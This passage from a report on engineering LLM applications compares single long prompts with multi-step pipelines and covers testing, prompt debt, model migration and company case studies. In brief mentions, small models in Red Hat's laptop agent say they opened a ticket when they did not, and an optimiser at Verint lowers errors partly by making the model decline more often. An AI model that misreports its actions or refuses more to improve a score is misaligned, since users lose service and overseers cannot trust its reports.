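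*Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) found larger effects in the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks, removed 22 of them one at a time, and used 22 test messages to measure how well the model followed the instructions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, removing the block about time estimates lowered average adherence by 0.140 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all the tests count equally, a lower score on that block's own test can explain at most 1/22 of a point, or about 0.045, so the rest of the drop must come from instructions that Mason had not changed.

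In a Spanish translation of the same prompt, removing the same block raised adherence by 0.078. Mason thinks commands such as "NEVER" have a different force in each language. After Mason rewrote three Spanish commands as plain statements of fact, the blocks mostly reinforced each other again. Each test ran only three times, and the tested model graded some of its own answers, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, an insurer that translates its prompt should test each language separately.

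### How many tests a change needs

If any of *n* text files can affect any other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to test. A chain of *n* stages needs *n* stage tests and *n* − 1 handoff tests.

| Files or stages | Pairs of files | Stage and handoff tests in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 45 | 19 |
| 20 | 190 | 39 |

OpenClaw's 10,000 community files would form about 50 million pairs. Lin and Liu suggest testing a sample, weighted towards pairs likely to interact. None of the four open-source systems they examined runs any test of this kind.

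The pair count overstates the work for a company with a fixed prompt. If the insurer always loads the same ten files, only one combination reaches customers, and the insurer can run all its test claims on that combination after each edit. The pairs become a problem when the combination varies, for instance because users install their own skills or the agent loads files on demand.

The chain count is too low in practice. When one stage's output format changes, every later stage that reads it needs a retest. In a chain of ten stages, a change to the third can affect seven others. Good pipelines are also rarely pure chains. Errors are prevented when the coverage call and a final check also receive the driver's original messages, but this adds connections that need tests. If every module can message every other, the number of connections is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 again, which is one reason multi-agent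 systems are hard to maintain. Even a pure chain needs some tests of the whole system, because every stage can pass its own tests while the driver gets the wrong sum.

### Prompt tests and prompt debt

A prompt may fail a test today and pass it tomorrow with no change, so one failed test doesn't show that a change broke something, as it usually would in ordinary software. Teams therefore keep a fixed set of cases with known answers, often called a golden set, and require a minimum pass rate. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set whenever the model, prompt templates, retrieval method or underlying documents change. The tests should catch new factual errors or weakened refusals but allow differences in wording.

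A small golden set can't reliably distinguish a prompt that meets its accuracy target from one that falls slightly short. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) gives an example specification for summarising support tickets that requires 97% agreement with a severity rubric on 114 cases, which allows three mistakes. If each case runs once, a prompt with a true agreement rate of 97% passes only about 55% of the time, and one that has slipped to 95% still passes 17% of the time.

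More cases or more repeats would help, but Dingler points out that they cost money. Teams can run code tests almost for free after every edit, but they pay for model calls each time they run a prompt test. The number of calls is the number of cases times the repeats times the calls per case. A conversation cost about $0.22 with the 55-step insurance procedure, so testing 100 claims with five repeats would cost about $110 per edit, not counting the simulated customers and the graders. The pipeline is clearly cheaper to test, because its coverage step takes one call per case and rules in code cost next to nothing to test.

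Averages also hide changes that cancel out. If an edit repairs six windscreen claims and breaks six claims involving borrowed cars, the pass rate stays the same. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) therefore counts repaired and broken cases separately across successive versions of a prompt. *CASPER* (2026) tracks groups of related cases, because a single failure may be due to chance and a drop in the overall pass rate is too coarse to act on.

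Teams that skip this work build up prompt debt, the later work caused by leaving prompts badly written, untested or undocumented. *PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025) measured the part that developers admit to in code comments. It searched 93,142 Python files from LLM projects for comments such as "TODO: refine the prompt template", found 6,042 admissions of unfinished work, and classified 998 of them by hand. Of these, 66 were about prompts, 45 about settings such as temperature, 43 about frameworks, 21 about cost, and six about fine-tuning or examples.

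Prompts were the largest source of debt specific to LLMs, but all five kinds together made up only 18% of the sample. The files date from January 2024, before most current agents existed, and the study doesn't compare designs.

Dingler argues that such comments show only the smaller part of the problem. Teams can't tell that a prompt has failed if nobody wrote down what it should do, and they don't see it getting worse if they have no tests. Most of the debt would then stay silent until something goes wrong in public. One of Dingler's examples is xAI's chatbot Grok. In May 2025, an unreviewed change to its system prompt put political content into thousands of unrelated conversations, and xAI responded by publishing its prompts and requiring reviews of changes. The argument is plausible, but Dingler doesn't measure silent debt, which may also be hard to measure.

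### Moving to a new model

Developers usually tune a prompt by trial and error, changing the wording until the outputs look right. The finished prompt therefore leaves out instructions for anything the model already did by default. A new model with different defaults may need those instructions.

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when Tursio ran its existing prompts on newer models. Tursio's search product turns questions into database queries, making an average of 33 model calls per question. Its prompts were written for GPT-4-32k, which often inferred what users meant. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally. When a question asked how something had developed "over time", for example, it did not include sorting by date. The old prompts passed 98% of Tursio's tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview, where some replies also broke the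 parser. More explicit prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%, but they grew from a few lines to a page.

Tripathi and colleagues say the first migration took a couple of months and that their new procedure cuts this to a couple of weeks. These rough figures from one company are among the few published on how long migration takes.

Other evidence suggests that prompts often still work well when moved to a new model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which makes call-centre software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The single prompt used to write the answers carried over "surprisingly well" to the new models. Rewriting it to follow the new supplier's advice, or with two automatic tools, gave no clear improvement. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for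 one of 11 models and moved to another lowered accuracy on a reasoning test by an average of 1.4%.

At Verint, much of the difficulty of migrating to a new model was showing that it was good enough. On the company's own questions, the best automatic grader accepted 91% of the correct answers but also 38% of the wrong ones. Casey and colleagues had people grade 146 answers and used the results to correct for the grader's errors. They also rejected two open models from OpenAI because neither reliably produced the XML that the rest of the product needs. They adopted two models, one for most of the service and one that can process files, so the next migration may involve both.

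Differences in output format cause problems even between versions of the same model. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 900 benchmark questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. On a test of exact instruction-following, the average score rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format.

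A driver reading a letter probably wouldn't notice such differences, but a program that requires an exact format might reject the reply. Each handoff in a pipeline therefore adds a place where a new model can fail even if the substance of its reply is right. A prompt-based agent can fail the same way in its tool calls. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were inconsistent, so a well-tuned application should have fewer changes than they found.

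A pipeline with several model calls also has several prompts to check and perhaps retune. Each prompt is shorter and can have its own tests. The insurer can move the intake call to a new model while keeping the coverage call on the old one, until the supplier shuts the old model down. But a new intake model may fill in the form slightly differently, which can change the coverage decisions even if the coverage prompt stays the same.

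*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effort by type of application. It collected 3,931 GitHub changes in which developers seemed to be moving away from a retired model, and counted what they edited.

| Type of application | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agents or tools | 5 | 63 |
| Document retrieval | 7 | 155 |
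| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Migrations touch more code in applications with more parts around the model. In a smaller, hand-checked sample, applications with only prompts again needed far fewer added lines, a median of 7 compared with 224 to 411 for the other types. But line counts are a poor measure of hours worked, since renaming a model takes one line and checking the results can take weeks. The categories also don't match the two designs, because a prompt-only application may make one model call or ten, and any system that handles the deer claim needs tools or a database. Larger applications would also need larger edits whatever their design.

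### Connecting to other systems

Every design needs a policy database, a payment system and a queue for the adjusters to handle the deer claim. In the pipeline, ordinary code calls these systems, and a developer writes each connection once. The prompt-based agent needs the same code behind its tools, and its tool descriptions also take up space in every call to the model. Editing one description can change how the model uses the other tools.

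The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives agents a common way to connect to outside tools. It saves developers from writing a new connection for each application, but it doesn't shorten the tool descriptions. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, read 399 GitHub comments about MCP. Users of one product reported prompts of about 11,700 tokens, of which 40%, or roughly 4,700 tokens, were MCP instructions. Those instructions alone were longer than the whole 55-step insurance procedure. Another application would not run because one tool's description exceeded 1,200 characters.

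Many teams also build on a framework such as LangChain, LangGraph or AutoGen, which supplies ready-made code for calling models, storing state and connecting agents. They then have to keep up with changes to the framework as well. Wang and colleagues analysed 8,710 GitHub discussions and attributed about a quarter of developers' technical obstacles to conflicts between versions. For example, many builds broke when LangChain moved to a new version of Pydantic, a library that checks data formats. AutoGen 0.4 introduced an architecture incompatible with that of version 0.2. One developer complained of going through seven layers of LangChain code to make a single change.

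Choosing a framework seems to be hard too. Wang and colleagues write that more than 80% of developers have trouble finding the one that best fits their needs, but their data come from GitHub projects and discussions, not a survey, so it is unclear what the 80% is a share of. The comments they collected are more informative. Developers praised LangChain and AutoGen for quick prototypes, but both had the highest maintenance complexity of the ten frameworks in the study. A team that chooses after a week of prototyping may therefore pick the framework it will later find hardest to maintain.

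In *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?*, Asgari, Panichella and colleagues (2025) sorted 3,191 Stack Overflow questions and 64,098 GitHub problem reports to see which problems last. Developers asked most often about installation and prompting, and usually got answers quickly. Questions about orchestration and document retrieval were less common, took longer to resolve and more often went unanswered. This fits the table of costs, because a single prompt avoids most orchestration problems. It doesn't show that a single prompt is cheaper overall, because people rarely report a prompt that has become slightly worse.

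PromptDebt provides weak evidence that frameworks add upkeep. Comments admitting unfinished work made up 2.4% of all comments in files that used only LangChain, against 1.7% in files that used only OpenAI's interface. But a pipeline doesn't have to use a framework. The insurer's four modules could be a few hundred lines of ordinary code around two model calls, which would leave fewer changes in outside software to keep up with.

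### Remedies and their limits

*Building scalable AI agents with modular prompt transpilation* (Mahesh, 2026), a post by a Google engineer, proposes building prompts like software. Prompt writers keep safety, tool use and so on in separate files, and a build program joins them into one prompt. The build fails if a file is missing, a variable has no value or two files include each other in a loop. It also fails if the finished prompt differs from the version the team approved, so nobody can change the live text by accident.

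For the rental exclusion, this would prevent some mistakes, such as leaving an old copy of the coverage rules in the complaints agent. But the model still receives one long text. The build program can't detect that two rules contradict each other, or that a new job type will raise a CV score. It makes changes easier to review and reverse, but the team still has to run the test claims.

Mahesh also suggests keeping only permanent rules in the base prompt and letting the agent fetch other files when it needs them. This shortens the context and reduces the chance of interference. But the agent may fail to open a file it needs, such as the one on exclusions, and judge the claim without it. The team also has more combinations of files to test.

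Automatic prompt optimisers rewrite a prompt, score it on test cases and keep the best version. They could make migration cheaper, but the results so far are mixed. At Verint, one optimiser reduced errors on the company's questions partly by making the model decline to answer more often, and it didn't improve accuracy on a public set. Dingler tried one on eight support tickets with an open model from OpenAI. The original prompt got six right and the optimised one got seven. The optimised prompt also contained some of the optimiser's reasoning and stopped in the middle of a guideline, and no check caught either fault.

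Another common recommendation is to put a layer of code between the application and the model suppliers, so that a team can switch models in one place. Kim concludes that such a layer makes a migration smaller. However, the median migration added 20 lines in projects that already had a layer and 8 in projects without one, probably because projects with a layer are larger to begin with. Even with a layer, a team still needs to check its prompts when it switches models.

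The insurer can avoid more of this work by keeping the exclusions out of its prompts, which is close to what Singh and colleagues recommend. A table could list each exclusion with its start date and the fact that triggers it. The pipeline's code would check the claim against the table, and a prompt-based agent could call a tool that does the same. Changing a start date would then mean editing one row and running a free test. A new kind of exclusion would still need someone to make sure the software asks the driver the right question. A model or an adjuster would also still have to decide whether a trip home after the last delivery counts as paid work. If a model decides, the insurer has to test it again whenever the model or its prompt changes.

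## What deployed systems use, and why

Most companies that run LLM applications for real users don't let the model decide the order of the work. The most detailed evidence comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues' *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with systems in production and 6 with systems in a final pilot. They also received 306 survey responses and analysed the 86 about systems in production or pilot use.

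### What 20 interviews and 86 survey responses found

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used a predefined workflow. For example, one team's system for approving insurance coverage of medical treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model works freely within each step but can't change the order of the steps. Only one team let an agent explore without such limits, and it ran the agent in a sandbox cut off from live systems and tested the results automatically.

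| What the teams reported | Share | Number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| The workflow is predefined | 80% | 20 interviewed |
| The team wrote its own code without an outside framework | 85% | 20 interviewed |
| The system runs at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 surveyed |
| People write the prompts, with or without a model's help | 79% | 53 surveyed |
| The prompt is under 500 tokens | 52% | 33 surveyed |
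| The prompt is over 10,000 tokens | 12% | 33 surveyed |
| The system uses more than one model | 59% | 22 surveyed |

Interviewees mostly said they made these choices for reliability. They accepted a less capable system so that they could control it, and they limited the damage it could do. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, so an agent could propose a server repair but an engineer had to carry it out. Another team put its own layer of functions between the agent and the production tools.

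The prompt lengths also suggest that most of these systems either keep their procedure outside the prompt or have a short procedure. A 500-token prompt is an eighth the length of the 55-step insurance procedure that Dennis and colleagues wrote. The very long prompts were typically for agents that talk to outside customers. Interviewees said these prompts had grown as teams added guardrails, exceptions and policy rules.

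Some teams keep an old model running beside its successor because upgrading would break the agent. Upgrades are also one reason 14 of the 20 interviewed teams don't train their own models. A trained model needs costly retraining whenever the underlying model changes, while a prompt may need only editing.

Only 3 of the 20 interviewed teams used an outside framework such as LangGraph, compared with 61% of the 29 surveyed systems for which respondents answered the question. Two interviewed teams began with a framework but replaced it with their own code before release. Interviewees said that the basic agent loop is easy to write, that frameworks fit badly with their companies' internal systems, and that security rules sometimes forbid outside libraries. Fifteen of the 20 teams work at large or well-established organisations, which probably have more engineers available to write their own code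 than the average survey respondent has.

### What these figures leave open

Pan and colleagues found the interviewed teams through their professional networks and at events about agents, and advertised the survey at similar events and on social media. Teams whose project had failed had little reason to take part, and companies with strict confidentiality rules often couldn't. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Every survey question was optional, so some percentages are based on very few answers. For example, the 12% of systems with prompts over 10,000 tokens are four systems. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the numbers as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

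The answers are also self-reports. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of 31 teams said that people check their system's output. But *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined 6,003 public workflows built with n8n, a tool for connecting models to other software with little programming, and found that only a small fraction included an explicit step for human approval. Both results can be right because people may check outputs outside the workflow, and many public n8n workflows are probably examples that no company depends on. Still, a team can report that people review its system's output even if the system can proceed without their approval.

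The survey's categories don't match the choice between one prompt and several modules either, because a team can predefine a workflow in code or in the text of a prompt. The ten-step limit is also less restrictive than it sounds, because Pan and colleagues describe it in one place as the number of steps before "user intervention". On that reading, an assistant that answers the driver and then waits for his next message would satisfy the limit, even if a single prompt contained the whole procedure and one model chose every step.

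Systems still at the prototype or research stage ran more steps without human intervention than deployed ones did. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that teams reduce autonomy as they approach release. That is plausible, but they did not follow any system over time. Loosely controlled prototypes may also be less likely to be released, or researchers may build agents for different tasks.

The study's main limitation is that it reports no team that built the same application both ways and compared the results. Only 39% of 31 teams had compared their agent even with ordinary software or human work. The study is good evidence that teams in 2025 preferred short, controlled runs and that the people responsible for these systems thought control made them more reliable, but it can't show that the same teams would have done worse with one long prompt. The teams also used 2025 models, such as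 Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and a team that found them unreliable on long procedures might choose differently now.

### What engineers tell conferences

*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) studied what practitioners say in public. The researchers collected 234 recorded talks from September 2024 to September 2025 and kept 138. One model extracted statements about architecture from each transcript, and three other models checked them against the transcript. Statements were kept if at least two agreed, and two of the researchers then reviewed the results.

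They advise engineers to give a system explicit structure, with clear subtasks, roles and workflows, and to expect most of the effort to go into connecting tools, managing stored information and monitoring. Many speakers recommended starting with very few agents and adding one only when it brings a measurable gain. Speakers also noted that systems that automate a process from end to end tend to follow a tightly controlled sequence, while assistants that converse with a user have more freedom.

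Su and colleagues warn that conference talks favour successes and that many come from vendors. A speaker whose company sells an orchestration platform is unlikely to report that a single prompt would have been enough. The article also doesn't give the number of talks behind each recommendation, so readers can't tell which are common. Some errors got past the checks, such as "Land Graph" and "Pedantic AI" in the list of frameworks, which look like misheard versions of LangGraph and Pydantic AI. The talks add breadth to the findings of Pan and colleagues but have the same bias towards projects that worked.

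### One long prompt or many short ones at Red Hat

Individual companies' accounts explain in more detail why a team changed its design. *Prompt engineering*, a February 2026 post from Red Hat, describes building an agent that handles employees' laptop replacement requests. The agent checks whether the employee is eligible, shows the available laptops and opens a ticket. Red Hat sells OpenShift AI, a platform for companies that run AI models themselves, and publishes the agent as a template for customers to adapt.

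The team began with one long prompt and Llama 4 Scout, a fairly small open model from Meta. This setup was not reliable enough once the tests included more varied conversations. A larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, was reliable enough with the same kind of prompt, and Google's Gemini 2.5 gave excellent results in early tests. But larger models cost more to run, so the team also wrote a version in which a LangGraph program gives the model a short prompt for each step and only the facts that step needs. Llama 4 Scout was reasonably consistent with this version.

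Much of that improvement came from checks between the steps. Small models often wrote that they would open a ticket but never opened one. The program therefore looks for a ticket number in the reply and repeats the step if there is none. It also makes the ticket tool available only in the step that needs it.

Red Hat runs both versions on 25 test conversations every night. The figures for one night were typical:

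| | One long prompt | A short prompt for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 154 | 326 |
| Input tokens | 630,648 | 180,043 |
| Output tokens | 31,282 | 35,818 |

The long prompt used 3.5 times as many input tokens as the short prompts, although a provider's discount for repeated text would reduce the difference in cost. The short prompts needed twice as many calls and felt slower on the same model.

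The multi-module agents were also harder to maintain. In one conversation, the program moved to the selection step after an error had prevented it from showing the list of laptops. Each time the employee asked for the list, the agent told them to choose from the options it had provided. New cases of this kind kept appearing despite the nightly tests. The agent that used one long prompt was instead too willing to follow requests outside its purpose. When a tester asked for a story about a magic frog, it wrote one, so the team had to add a list of forbidden topics. But it could also handle reasonable requests that nobody had planned for, such as repeating the ticket number.

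Red Hat advises teams to start with one long prompt and the most capable model they can afford, build thorough tests, and only then try smaller models and shorter prompts. Its template still uses the long prompt by default. The advice is fairly credible because Red Hat sells a platform for hosting open models, which gives it some interest in recommending smaller models instead. But it doesn't publish success rates for either version, and its tests use generated conversations rather than conversations with real employees. The long prompt also sits behind a separate routing agent that chooses a specialist for each request, so even the simpler version has more than one module.

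### Anthropic and Cognition, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, two companies published apparently opposite advice a day apart. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, argues against systems with several agents. In Yan's example, a lead agent splits the job of copying the game Flappy Bird between two others. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that doesn't match it. Sending both agents the original request helps with the misunderstanding, but they can still choose clashing visual styles because neither sees what the other is doing. Yan concluded that agents should share their full history, and that every action contains unstated decisions, which can conflict when several agents act at once. The simplest solution Yan gave is to have one agent do everything in sequence, with another model added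 to condense the history for very long jobs.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the Research feature of its Claude assistant, in which a lead agent plans a search, starts several subagents that search the web in parallel, and combines their findings. Anthropic, which charges developers by the token to use its models, reported that on its own test of research questions, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched one at a time and failed.

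The gain required many more tokens. By Anthropic's figures, agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. *Harness Engineering* (2026) notes that the larger figure is relative to a simple chat, not to a well-built single agent. Together, the two figures imply that multi-agent systems used roughly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

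Anthropic also reported that on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the differences in performance. It concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly by using enough tokens. The 90.2% figure is therefore hard to attribute to the design itself, because Anthropic doesn't report a comparison at equal token budgets, which Tran and Kiela considered an essential control. However, a single agent couldn't always use a larger budget, since all its searches have to fit into one context.

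The two posts conflicted less than their titles suggest. Anthropic warned that multi-agent systems are a poor fit for most coding tasks, because the parts of those tasks depend on one another. Two research agents can search the same site without harm because they mostly read, but two coding agents can write incompatible code. Yan wrote in a 2026 follow-up that the two posts had reached similar conclusions about where to start, which was with subagents that only read.

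Both companies have since become more specific. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) recommended starting with a single agent. Some teams had spent months on elaborate designs and then found that a better prompt for one agent did equally well. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent versions used 3 to 10 times as many tokens on equivalent tasks. It named three situations in which several agents consistently do better:

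- when one part of the job would fill the context with text that is irrelevant to the rest
- when parts of the job can run in parallel
- when specialised agents would choose between tools better, for instance because a single agent has more than 20

Anthropic also advised dividing work according to what each agent needs to know, not by job title. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it knows why it made each choice. In one experiment, agents acting as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) added that teams sometimes choose a pattern because it sounds sophisticated. Anthropic earns more when customers use more tokens, so this advice runs against its immediate interest. However, it doesn't say how many teams it observed or publish its experiments.

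Yan moved partway in the other direction in *Multi-Agents* (2026). Cognition now runs several agents on one task, but only one of them makes changes. A separate agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, 58% of them severe. Yan was surprised that this works best when the reviewer starts without the coding agent's history, which goes against the earlier advice to share everything. Yan attributes this partly to the reviewer having to question the code from the outside, and partly to the short context, which lets the model notice more. Anchan and Sen measured the same gain from a fresh context. After the review, the coding agent, which knows what the user wanted, decides which of the reported bugs to fix.

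Another experiment let a small, fast model consult a more capable one when it was stuck. That worked poorly because the small model was bad at detecting when it needed help. Pairing Claude and GPT models of similar strength worked better. Devin can also now split a large job among copies of itself and manage them, although Yan considers loose swarms of agents mostly a distraction. Cognition sells all of this, and Yan doesn't report false alarms from the reviewer or how many of the bugs Devin would have found if told to check its own work.

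### Customer service: towards a script, and partly back

Salesforce, which sells software for sales and customer service, originally let the model in its Agentforce platform decide each step from written instructions. In a guide for software architects, Salesforce explains that these agents had no record of which steps a customer had completed. They sometimes sent people back to steps they had finished, and developers couldn't enforce a sequence. The version released to all customers in February 2026 adds Agent Script, which lets developers set certain steps and conditions in code and leave the rest to the model.

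Salesforce's *Proving the Power of Script* uses Datasite, which makes software for mergers and acquisitions, as its example. Datasite's support agent originally relied only on natural-language instructions. Grant Roberson, who runs the agent, had written paragraphs of repeated instructions to force the right behaviour, and he replaced many of them with scripted conditions. The deflection rate, the share of conversations that never reach a human, rose from the low 60s to an average of 82%. Customers rate the agent 4.8 out of 5, about the same as the human team.

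The deflection figure is weak evidence that the answers improved, because one of the new rules requires customers to ask a question before they can reach a person. Customers who used to ask for a human immediately now have to try the agent first, so the rate would probably have risen even if the agent's answers had stayed the same. Roberson's review of about 400 conversations is better evidence. He found only two without a good answer, compared with about a third before. But he was checking a system he had built, and Salesforce, which published the story to sell Agent Script, doesn't explain how the earlier figure was measured.

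According to *The "Intern" in the Machine*, Salesforce's customer-service agent began with a broad instruction to be helpful and ended up recommending competitors' software. The team then told it never to mention another company's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. The team settled on an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee, which required judgment that no fixed rule could capture. Salesforce compares current agents to interns who need a script, and expects to loosen the scripts as agents prove reliable.

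Salesforce has stopped developing the old builder, and since July 2026 customers have been able to create new agents only in the new one, so some of the shift towards scripts will not reflect customers' preferences.

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million customers, builds customer support agents for its own use, not for sale, and lets the model control the conversation. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five of these agents, for card delivery, card management, credit limits, debt and product questions. Each is a prompt-composed agent whose instructions, reply templates, tool descriptions and procedures are separate pieces of text with their own version numbers. Under the procedure for a missing card, the model explains what it is going to do, fetches the delivery data, asks questions that depend on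 the type of address, and offers a new card if that doesn't solve the problem.

Nubank moved some of the work into code. When a task always needs the same lookups, such as the carrier's tracking data and the bank's order records, one tool now runs them all, so the model can't do them in the wrong order or lose a result. Tools that change anything are safe to call twice, so a retry can't send a second card. The agents also have to pass certain compliance checks.

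In a large A/B test, the new card-delivery agent scored 37 points higher than earlier agents on a measure of how likely customers are to recommend the service. The share of customers it helped without a human rose 29 points. Gupta and colleagues note that sending hard cases to people can usually raise satisfaction, but can't explain a gain on both measures. Satisfaction was still 10 points below that of expert human staff, and the gap was larger for debt.

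Nubank's is the best-measured of the company cases because it compared versions on real customers. It still doesn't show which design is better, because Nubank changed its prompts, tools and testing together and compared the result with its own earlier agents, not with a scripted system. The paper attributes much of the progress to better testing.

Salesforce and Nubank therefore disagree about whether a program or the model should lead the conversation, but both use code for the steps that must always happen and leave the conversation to the model.

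### One company that built both

Companies with a working system rarely build the alternative, so most accounts of practice cover only which design a team chose and whether it was satisfied. Red Hat built both but published only costs. A fuller comparison comes from Westermo, a Swedish maker of industrial network equipment. Westermo tests its devices every night, and when a test fails, engineers search logs from several devices to find the cause. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, built a single agent and a multi-agent system for this work. In the multi-agent version, an orchestrator directed four specialists, which fetched the test's details, identified the devices involved, analysed the logs and wrote the report. Both systems used GPT-5.4, with the same data, kinds of tools and report format.

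Jansson and colleagues ran each system 30 times on each of two real failures, producing 120 reports in all. The single agent took about 40 seconds per report and the multi-agent system about 130. A report cost about 0.75 Swedish kronor from the single agent and 1.5 to 1.75 from the multi-agent system. The single agent used more tokens, but most were repeated text that the supplier charges less for. Its reports were also more consistent. They had a model group the reports that reached similar conclusions, and the largest group was bigger for the single agent on both failures.

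Six employees then rated the reports on qualities such as correctness, clarity and usefulness. The single agent's report had the higher median rating on every quality for one failure, and the multi-agent system's report did better for the other. One participant said that if the reports had been shuffled, "I would not have seen any difference". Westermo concluded that the single agent was the more practical starting point.

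With two failures and six raters, the study is too small to detect a modest difference in quality, and specialists might do better on harder failures. Jansson and colleagues wrote the single agent's prompt first and then divided it among the other agents, so the multi-agent version may have had less tuning. Both systems followed a procedure written in prompts, so the comparison doesn't cover a pipeline in which code sets the order of steps.

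The model fees for all 120 reports came to about 140 kronor. The expensive part of such a comparison is building a second system and finding people to judge the results, which may be why so few companies have published comparisons.
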